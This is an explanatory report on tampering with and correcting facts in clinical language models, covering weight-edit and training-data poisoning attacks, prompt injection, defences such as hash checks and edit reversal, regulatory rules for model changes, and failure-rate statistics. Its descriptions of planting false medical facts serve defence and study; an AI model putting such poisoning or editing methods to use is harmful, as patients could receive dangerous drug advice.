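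Edited facts transfer poorly, which still limits an attacker. A company that wanted a model to favour its drug in treatment plans would face the same difficulty as the researchers who tried to teach models new trial results. The risk is clearest for questions that a model answers in one step, such as the maximum daily dose of a painkiller.

### Poisoned training data

False facts can also enter a model through its training text. Alber and colleagues published the main medical study of this in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that they replaced 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation, and harmful completions rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

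A share of 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, is still a lot of text for a large model. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, it comes to 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each.

| | Weight edit | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's weights | The ability to publish text that a developer may collect |
| Control over the result | High for one chosen answer | Lower, because the developer decides what to train on and how |
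| Models affected | The altered copy and any models built on it | The official model and every copy of it |
| Does comparison with the official copy reveal it? | Yes | No, because the official copy has the same fault |

The 4.8% and Han and colleagues' 36.0% can't show which attack is more effective, because one measures harmful text and the other measures changed exam answers. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (January 2026) lists success rates of 60% to 80% for attacks on language models that used 250 to 500 poisoned samples, but those rates come from laboratory tests on standard text datasets.

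*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, from August 2026, argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing problem than poisoned training for systems that search documents or act as agents. In prompt injection, hostile instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note change the model's behaviour when it reads them. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that false text in the prompt can have a strong effect. When a method supplied false facts to DeepSeek-R1 at question time, the model used them correctly in 70% of multi-step questions, far more than any model edited with ROME.

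### Checking where a model came from

The simplest defence is to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer released. Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If the hospital's copy has a different hash from the official one, someone has changed the file or it has become corrupted.

A digital signature adds evidence of who released the model. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and the hospital checks the signature with a matching public key. Neither check shows that the model's facts are right, because a signed model could still have errors from poisoned or outdated training data.

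Both checks work best on the original download, because legitimate changes also alter the hash. A hospital that fine-tunes or compresses a model needs a new hash for each version and a record of the changes. Han and colleagues propose keeping a permanent history of every update and requiring automated medical tests and clinician approval before anyone accepts a new version. They acknowledge that these measures have not been extensively tested at scale, and that regulators would find it hard to track the hashes.

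When the hashes differ, a developer who has the official weights can subtract them from the supplier's. A rank-one change to a single matrix would stand out. If the supplier has also fine-tuned the model, changes throughout the network could make a planted fact hard to pick out. Repeating the fine-tuning on the official copy is safer.

The developer can also ask both models the same medical questions and review every answer that differs. General benchmarks are a poor substitute here too. Mao and colleagues found that after five false edits with ROME, Llama3-8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2% to 61.1%. Its mathematics score stayed at 99.6%, which is suspiciously high because Chen and colleagues measured 77.9% for an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same test. But on the separate locality test for ROME, the model kept only 41.7% of its answers.

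Even a large drop on a general exam isn't proof of tampering. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model's MMLU accuracy fell by 4.39 points after training on false information, but the same amount of training on true information lowered it almost as much, leaving it only 0.31 points higher.

### Finding and undoing an edit

Without an official copy, a defender has to look for signs of the edit in the model itself. Mao and colleagues trained a classifier that detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL with high accuracy. It didn't generalise well to editing methods it hadn't seen, so finding no edit would be weak evidence that the model is unedited.

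Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, went further and recovered the planted answer from the altered weights. They trained a model on 600 edited matrices, each paired with the answer its edit had inserted. The model could then produce the answer for a matrix it hadn't seen, without the original weights or the question behind the edit.

The researchers also tried to remove the edit. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. A ROME edit adds a strong rank-one change, so they expected it to be among the largest pieces. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece matched the edit almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama-3-8B, the edit was spread over several pieces. The researchers deleted the largest pieces one after another and checked whether the model's old answer returned.

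| Model | Planted answer recovered from the weights | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

(The last two columns use the number of deleted pieces that worked best for each model, and the researchers judged the original answer by its next token.)

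Mao and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that weight edits are difficult to reverse without the original model. But the reversal test they describe used prompts to undo corrections also made in the prompt, so Youssef and colleagues' results are better evidence about weight edits. In those results, one in five original answers on Llama-3-8B was still not restored. The tests also used general facts, and most of the main ones involved one edit at a time. A hospital that knew the planted answer was "hypoglycaemia" would know what to investigate, but not necessarily which drug the edit had linked to it.

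If a hospital edits its own model, removing every edit would also remove its legitimate corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to reverse chosen edits while keeping the rest. It uses standard general-knowledge test sets rather than medical ones.

Retraining a poisoned model on true statements may not fully repair it. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a poisoned model retrained this way preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A clean model given the same training scored 88.4%. This happened in only one model, over three runs, and when the false statements had been added beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the poisoned model still scored 82.7%. Even so, a hospital that discovers tampering should restore a clean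 copy of the model, if it has one, rather than try to correct the altered one.

### Checking the answers

A hospital can also check the model's outputs, which could catch falsehoods from any source. Alber and colleagues compared outputs with a biomedical knowledge graph similar to the one behind MedCF. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this caught 91.9% of harmful outputs (recall) and that 81.3% of its warnings were correct (precision). The review also gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which fits a precision of about 80.3% better, so one of the figures may be slightly wrong.

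The share of correct warnings would probably be much lower in ordinary use. If half the outputs in the test were harmful, those figures imply that the check also flagged a little over a fifth of the harmless ones. If only 10 of 1,000 answers in a hospital were harmful, the check would catch about nine of them but also flag more than 200 harmless answers. Clinicians might soon ignore the warnings.

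Searching for the exact planted claim is a poor alternative because it misses variations of that claim. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Of the model's 36 answers, 15 included false claims about arson arrests, but only seven of those gave the posts' figure of 183. A search for that number would have missed the other eight. Similarly, a model edited to recommend an overdose might recommend a different dose that is still too high.

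A knowledge graph has to be current and record exceptions. Checking against an outdated graph will flag new recommendations and accept withdrawn ones. Han and colleagues give the example of a model generating the claim that aspirin is safe for all children, although the drug can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but life-threatening illness, in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. If the graph contained only the triple (aspirin, treats, fever), the check would not catch a recommendation of aspirin for a child with flu.

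## What do regulators require when a clinical model is changed after release?

If a clinical model is a medical device, its manufacturer generally needs new approval for a change that could significantly affect safety, unless the original approval already includes a plan for that change. Many clinical models are not medical devices, and their developers can correct a drug recommendation without asking a regulator. The main US and EU rules don't mention knowledge editing, so we have to infer how they apply to an edit.

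### When is a language model a medical device?

What regulators require depends mostly on the product's intended purpose. Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation uses a similar definition. A company that markets a language model for choosing cancer treatments has probably made a device, but a company that sells the same model for general writing and questions hasn't made one just because a user asks about chemotherapy. In the US, the FDA can also infer the purpose from the product's design and marketing, so a disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is a device.

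Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026) explains. The right-hand column applies them to language models, which the guidance doesn't discuss.

| Condition for the exemption | What it means for a language model |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals | A model that reads X-rays is a device |
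| It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines | A text-based assistant can meet this |
| It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't direct it | A model that advises patients doesn't qualify |
| The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation | The model must show where its advice comes from, and the decision can't be urgent |

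The FDA relaxed the third condition in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

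The fourth condition is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also be able to identify the source, such as a guideline with its date or version, and see how the patient matches its criteria. Retrieval suits this condition better than weight editing because it can show the passage an answer is based on.

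Exempt software also has to stay current. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that tells a clinician whether a patient belongs to the group for which a cancer drug is approved, according to the drug's current labelling. After the manufacturer withdrew sacituzumab govitecan's indication for urothelial cancer, a tool that still listed the drug as approved for that use would no longer have fitted this example. It might have lost its exemption, though the guidance doesn't state what happens to software that becomes outdated.

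Another of the agency's examples is a warning that a patient with asthma shouldn't receive a non-selective beta-blocker such as propranolol. If an edit about tremor stopped an exempt model from giving that warning, a patient could be harmed, and no regulator would have reviewed the edit beforehand.

### Where general-purpose chatbots stand

The FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device if it has a medical purpose, although the agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some lower-risk products. As of late 2026, a general-purpose chatbot that answers health questions therefore appears to remain outside device regulation unless its maker gives it a medical purpose. It is less clear when adding health features would make a general chatbot a device.

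The FDA's advisory committee on digital health has discussed language models without resolving this. It met in November 2025 to consider generative AI for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the products under discussion as those intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition.

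Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* reports that the FDA asked the committee about a prescription therapy device built on a large language model. The device was a scenario for discussion, not an authorised product, so it doesn't show what evidence the FDA would accept for a particular edit.

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest class. An assistant that helps urologists choose cancer drugs could therefore be exempt in the US but a high-risk device in the EU.

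### When does a software change need a new US submission?

A medical device usually reaches the US market by one of three routes. A 510(k) submission shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices.

A manufacturer with a 510(k) device needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which generally requires a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer documents smaller changes and the reasons for them in its own quality system.

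FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is the main guidance on which software changes need a new 510(k). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, summarised the 2016 draft, under which a new 510(k) was likely to be needed if a change could create or alter a hazardous situation, require a new safeguard or affect how the device works clinically. It was unlikely to be needed if the change only returned the device to the specifications of its last cleared version.

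A developer might argue that correcting an outdated fact is that kind of repair. But suppose the FDA cleared a model in 2024 that recommended considering sacituzumab govitecan. Medicine has since changed, but the model still behaves as it did when it was cleared, and an edit would make it give an answer that the cleared version never gave. The argument is stronger if the cleared specification was "gives advice consistent with the current guideline", because the old answer no longer meets that specification.

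Even then, the developer would have to consider the edit's side effects, because a weight edit can change answers about other drugs, which could create a new hazard. Under these criteria, a weight edit to treatment advice would probably need a new submission unless the developer had strong evidence that nothing else important had changed.

US rules require manufacturers to report a correction to the FDA within 10 working days if they make it to reduce a health risk posed by a device. A developer that edits a harmful recommendation out of a clinical model may therefore have to report the change even if it doesn't need new clearance.

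### Getting approval for changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission for each one. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, through any of the three routes. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

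A predetermined change control plan consists of a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and validating them, and an impact assessment. The December 2024 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* explains in detail what each should contain.

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can verify and validate. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. The last point would matter for a system that follows European guidelines in Madrid and American ones in Boston. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

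The FDA's examples of suitable changes include retraining a model on new data to improve its performance, but not correcting individual medical facts. The main difficulty is specifying such corrections in advance, because a manufacturer writing a plan in 2026 can't describe a 2027 guideline. The plan could instead specify the source, the disease, the kind of recommendation, the editing method and the tests. Retraining offers some precedent, since the manufacturer doesn't know exactly what the new data will contain either. A plan to "correct any outdated medical fact" would probably be too broad.

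The **modification protocol** covers how the manufacturer manages data, retrains the model, evaluates performance, and releases the update and informs users. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It also explains how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the tests reflect the current standard of care.

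The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing only with the previous version could miss gradual damage, because each edit might cause a loss too small to notice. The manufacturer should also test specifications that the change isn't meant to affect but might. For an edited model, these comparisons and tests check locality and whether earlier edits are retained.

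If the modified device fails an evaluation and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not release the change. This prevents a bad edit from reaching patients but leaves the old advice in place. A sensible plan for treatment advice would include a fallback, such as switching off answers about the affected drug until a correction passes evaluation.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer compares the device with each modification against the unmodified device and weighs the modification's benefits and risks. It also explains how the tests will keep the device safe, how one change affects another, and what all the changes do together. The combined effect is especially important for weight edits, because the damage from successive edits adds up.

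The FDA expects that a significant change outside a manufacturer's authorised plan will probably need a new submission, and it can take legal action over a device that deviates from the plan. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. For example, if an authorised plan named MEMIT as the editing method, the manufacturer probably couldn't switch to MedREK without going back to the FDA.

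The FDA also recommends that the labelling mention the plan, so that users know the device can change. After an update, it recommends that the labelling describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. A urologist could then read, for example, that the assistant's advice on bladder cancer had changed in March.

### The FDA's 2026 proposals for generative AI

The guidance on these plans covers AI devices in general, and much of it was written with conventional machine learning in mind. HospiMedica's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Regulating Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. The FDA is asking for comments on the paper, which creates no new requirements. The paper covers both assessment before release and monitoring afterwards, according to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework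 for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026).

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes a possible approach in which the assessment before release would set a baseline and the manufacturer would retest a modified device on the same capabilities, possibly under a change control plan. Monitoring could include repeating those tests periodically, watching for drift, and having independent clinicians review samples of real questions and answers. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring.

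Like other broad benchmarks, these repeated tests could easily miss one new error about a contraindication. They could also mark a correct update as wrong if their answer key still listed sacituzumab govitecan as the right answer. The manufacturer would therefore need to update the answer key along with the model, and someone independent should check that the manufacturer hadn't changed the key to suit the model.

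### Two sets of rules in the European Union

An AI medical device in the EU must comply with the Medical Device Regulation and, eventually, the AI Act. The two laws use different tests to determine whether a change is important.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the term "significant change" has a narrow legal role: devices certified under the older EU rules can stay on the market for a transitional period only if their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, treats a changed algorithm as significant, but the correction of an error as minor if the error poses no safety risk. So the more dangerous a wrong medical answer is, the harder it is to call an edit that corrects it minor.

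For class III devices certified under the current Regulation, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that assesses devices, must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. For certified devices in lower classes, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about plans for substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. The Regulation as adopted in 2017 has no equivalent of the US change control plan.

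The AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which under Rule 11 covers most software that informs treatment. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are:

| Date | High-risk systems affected |
|---|---|
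| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices |

These duties could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and the rules on medical devices.

The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification" after release. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. An edit doesn't count if the provider planned it from the start and the assessors reviewed that plan.

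The Act also has a more specific provision for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but it refers to systems that "continue to learn" after release. A finished model that a developer edits by hand doesn't clearly count as such a system, so the general definition is the safer basis for a planned edit. Neither provision appears to waive the need for the notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation.

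A high-risk system already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A large programme of weight edits after August 2028 might therefore bring an older device under the Act. It is unclear whether a single edit would be enough.

### The UK and international principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also bases device status on the software's medical purpose. Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices* notes that the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have jointly published five principles for change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should be focused, risk-based, supported by evidence, transparent and designed to cover the device's whole life. A plan to update one disease area from one named guideline would fit them better than an open-ended right to edit. The principles are not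 binding, and a regulator that has agreed to them may still not accept a plan authorised in another country.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has also published principles for machine learning in devices. Under these principles, developers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining, but the principles include no rule for when an edit needs approval.

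### Removing sacituzumab govitecan under each set of rules

Suppose a company sells an assistant that shows urologists the treatment options for a particular patient. In March 2025, the European guideline drops sacituzumab govitecan. The company can either edit the model's weights or, if the assistant retrieves its guidelines, replace the 2024 edition with the new one. The table gives the most likely outcomes, all inferred from the rules described above, including the AI Act's future duties.

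| Status of the assistant | Weight edit | Replacing the retrieved guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt in the US | No submission, but the clinician may be unable to check the basis for the new answer | No submission, and the assistant can cite the new edition |
| US device without a plan | Probably a new submission | Possibly only internal documentation |
| US device with a suitable plan | Release after passing the planned tests | Release after passing the planned tests |
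| Class III device in the EU | Probably needs the notified body's approval | May need approval, because the advice changes |
| High-risk system under the AI Act | New assessment if the edit was unplanned and affects compliance | Same test, but an effect on compliance is less likely |

The case for treating document replacement and weight editing differently is strongest for a US device without a plan. If the FDA cleared the assistant to present options from the current European guideline, replacing the document keeps the assistant within its specification. The company would have a weaker argument for this if the cleared specification named the 2024 edition. In either case, a weight edit needs more justification because it changes the part of the system that answers every other question.

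But replacing the document may not count as a minor change, because regulators look at a change's effect as well as its technical form. This change alters advice about a cancer drug, and giving such advice is the device's purpose. The company would still need to check that the model doesn't recommend the drug based on what it learned in training.

A plan for the weight edit would need acceptance criteria for both the correction and the behaviour that should stay the same. If the assistant stopped recommending the drug for urothelial cancer but no longer recognised its approved use in breast cancer, the edited model couldn't be released under the plan.

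### Who is responsible when the model's supplier makes the edit?

Many clinical products run on a language model from another company. As Innolitics explains, if that supplier edits the model, the medical product can change without any action by its manufacturer. Question 24 of the FDA's discussion paper covers this problem. The agency has asked for comments but hasn't issued a rule.

Under existing US rules, the device manufacturer appears to be responsible for a supplier's edit, because it holds the authorisation and must assess changes and control its suppliers through its quality system. If the edit significantly changed the device, the manufacturer probably couldn't defend itself by saying that another company had made the edit. A change control plan wouldn't help unless it covered supplier updates and the manufacturer had tested this update before using it.

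The manufacturer can reduce the risk with a contract that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version available, give notice of every edit, and allow time for testing before a switch. If the manufacturer runs a downloaded model, it can also compare hashes to confirm that the weights haven't changed. It can't do this for a model on the supplier's servers, so it would have to rely on the contract and repeat its medical tests regularly, though those tests might not cover the edited fact.

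The AI Act divides the duties more explicitly. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name is the provider and must ensure that the system complies. A company that supplies a component must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Developers of general-purpose models must also document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. None of these duties clearly requires a supplier to disclose that it has changed a single fact about a drug, so the manufacturer should require that disclosure in the contract.

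Responsibility can also move to a hospital that edits a model. Under the Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that could affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The AI Act has a similar rule for anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. A hospital that edited a commercial assistant's weights to remove sacituzumab govitecan could become legally responsible for the whole device, including answers it never meant to change. Asking the manufacturer to make the correction would usually be safer, although patients could receive the old advice while the hospital waited.

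## How reliable must a correction be before deployment?

Nobody appears to have published a maximum failure rate for a corrected medical fact, so a developer has to choose one. Under a relative standard, an edit is acceptable if patients are safer with it than with the unedited model or whatever else they could use. An absolute standard requires the failure rate for each fact that is dangerous to get wrong to stay below a fixed limit, however bad the alternatives are. When an error could kill someone, it probably makes sense to require both.

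### The case for accepting an imperfect edit

Suppose 100 people a month ask a question that depends on one fact, and the unedited model always answers it incorrectly. An edit that corrects half of the answers, which is about what the better editing methods score on MedEditBench, would leave 50 people a month misinformed. If the developer withholds that edit for three months while looking for a better one, 300 people get the wrong answer in that time instead of 150.

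Rowe (2026) argues in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* that no health system would meet the standard people apply to AI. Estimates put diagnostic error in ordinary healthcare at 10 to 15%, yet nobody warns patients to avoid their doctor.

Withholding advice can also be dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. Following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

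But doing nothing is an easy alternative to beat, because most patients have other sources of advice. In *AI Isn't Ready for Your Patients*, the blogger liminalmd describes a study in which people who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios did no better than people who used Google. An edit should also beat alternatives such as retrieving the current guideline or switching off answers about the drug.

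The comparison must also include the edit's side effects. If the model answers 10,000 other medical questions a month, an edit that makes 0.5% of those answers wrong creates 50 new errors and cancels its benefit. The new errors could also be more dangerous than the old ones.

### The case for a fixed limit

The best argument for an absolute standard is that a model's errors are systematic. A model can give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks, while a doctor who misremembers a dose endangers only their own patients. Two women made this point in the Swedish interviews reported in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*. Most of the women interviewed expected medical AI to make no errors, although they forgave radiologists for theirs.

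A fixed limit also rules out bad edits that would pass only because the unedited model was worse. If the unedited model is always wrong, an edit that fails 90% of the time is an improvement and could pass the relative test. Leaving a wrong answer in place for a tenth of patients is also harder to defend once the developer knows that it can injure someone.

No one seems to have defended a specific number for clinical language models, but some researchers score them in a way that fits the absolute view. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, grade absolute contraindications, such as codeine for children, as simply safe or unsafe. On contraindicated drugs, the top model, MedGPT, scored 0.92 out of 1 and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.62. If those scores are pass rates, even the best model failed 8% of the time. (MedGPT's maker employs several of the researchers,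 and all the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.)

The published tolerances are mostly opinions about other kinds of AI. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed 44 staff in a Danish radiology department after a new algorithm for knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans. The algorithm had an error rate of 13% in an earlier validation, and human readers had 10 to 14%, so neither met the limit for AI. The researchers doubt that AI always needs a stricter limit than humans, especially where staff are scarce.

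Many German surgeons surveyed in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI to match or beat experienced specialists, and they set a stricter standard for treatment decisions than for screening. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* found that patients with this eye disease cared more about the error rate and whether someone checked the result than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

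### How often do clinicians catch wrong advice?

A developer might tolerate more failures if a clinician reads the advice before acting on it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians made 736 decisions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

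In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where none of CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These are small numbers, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder.

Outdated advice is likely to come with convincing citations, as in the sacituzumab case. The 64.6% figure may also be optimistic for such cases, because it covers only physicians who already had the right answer, and a clinician who learned the same old guideline as the model would not have it.

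Other studies also found that clinicians often accept wrong advice:

- *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms.
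- *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted a quarter of them, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment.
- *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Clinicians do better at checking drafts of their own notes. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But clinicians know what happened in the appointment, while they may not know what changed in a guideline. The review also notes that omissions are hard to spot, and they caused more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu's team found.

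Clinicians can reject right answers too, which reduces the benefit of an edit. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, the physician switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, but only 34.0% of the time otherwise. A weight edit supplies no citation, so clinicians may reject some of its corrections.

### Working out a limit

A developer can start from the number of injuries it considers tolerable. If N is the number of questions a year that depend on the fact, f the failure rate, c the share of wrong answers that clinicians catch, and s the chance that following a wrong answer causes a serious injury, then

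injuries per year = N × f × (1 − c) × s

Suppose there are 100 questions a month (N = 1,200 a year), clinicians catch 65% of wrong answers, and one in ten patients who follow the wrong advice is seriously injured. To keep injuries to one every ten years, f has to be at most 0.1 / (1,200 × 0.35 × 0.1), or about 0.24%. If clinicians catch only 35%, the limit drops to 0.13%.

With no clinician involved, it is 0.08%. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* discusses a commentary by Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, who argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians working with AI. A hospital that used AI alone would need corrections about three times as reliable as those in the first example.

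The limit also depends on how many people use the model. If a public chatbot gets 100 times as many of these questions, its failure rate would have to be 100 times lower to keep the number of injuries the same.

The developer then has to show that the edit meets the limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, the value at which that chance falls to 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

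| Limit on the failure rate | Independent tests needed, with no failures | Wrong answers a year at the limit, from 1,200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% (the Danish staff's tolerance) | About 44 | 82 |
| 1% | 300 | 12 |
| 0.24% | About 1,250 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 1 |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. After fixing that failure, the developer needs new test questions, because the edit might now work only on the old ones.

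Even when each edit is very likely to hold, a model with many edits can be likely to have at least one that fails. If 100 edits each hold with probability 0.99, independently, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a 95% chance that all 100 hold, each needs a probability of about 0.9995. Edits that interfere with each other don't fail independently, though. If failures come in groups, the chance of having none is higher than 0.37, but one bad update could break many corrections at once.

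### Why 300 paraphrases are not 300 tests

An edit that works for one wording of a question will probably work for many others, because reworded questions test the same fact in nearly the same way. The edit could still fail on every patient case.

Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of tests, m is the number of wordings per question, and ρ measures how closely the results within a question agree, from 0 to 1. With 30 questions in 10 wordings each and ρ = 0.8, the 300 tests are worth about 37. The upper bound is then about 8% instead of 1%. If every test passes, the results contain no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each question once.

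Getting the same answer to different wordings of a question doesn't show that the answer is right. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that models could answer very consistently and still be wrong, which it calls "reliable incorrectness".

The best way to get independent tests is to draw them at random from the questions people really ask. The 3/n rule then bounds the failure rate in actual use, even if some of the questions are similar. It gives no such bound for 300 questions written by a developer, because those may leave out the situations in which the edit fails.

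### Scoring the worst of several answers

Asking the same question repeatedly tests how much the answer varies by chance. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that medical answers varied substantially between runs even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was low. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the next user will also get a correct answer.

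Some benchmarks, including OpenAI's HealthBench, take several answers to each question and count only the lowest score. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) does this for 74 dental cases, with 10 answers each. For each case, it draws k of the 10 scores at random and keeps the lowest, then averages the results over all cases. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues on 60 cases, scores fell by a third to two-thirds when only the worst of 10 answers counted.

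If each answer is either right or wrong, the worst-of-10 score is the chance that ten people in a row get the right answer. That chance is 90% for an edit that works 99% of the time, but only 35% for one that works 90% of the time.

These scores can also show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain questions. In *CARM* (2026), which is not about medicine, one version of the model Qwen3.5-9B got 70.4% of single answers right, and got all 16 answers right on 44.4% of problems. If it had been equally reliable on every problem, it would have got all 16 right on only about 0.4% of them. The model must have been almost always right on some problems and often wrong on others. *CARM* warns that worst-of-several scores don't measure how well a model copes with changed inputs, so a developer still needs to test the model on new wordings and new patients.

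### When only the direct answer changes

An edit that changes the model's direct answer but not its advice is especially hazardous because it can pass the test meant to catch it. The best methods in MedKIT had this problem, and Thede and colleagues warn that closed questions with fixed answers can't reveal it.

Suppose 20 of the 100 monthly questions ask directly about a drug's status, and the other 80 describe a patient and ask what to do. If an edit corrects 95% of the direct answers and none of the advice, 81 people are still misinformed, but the edit would still score 95% on a release test of direct questions.

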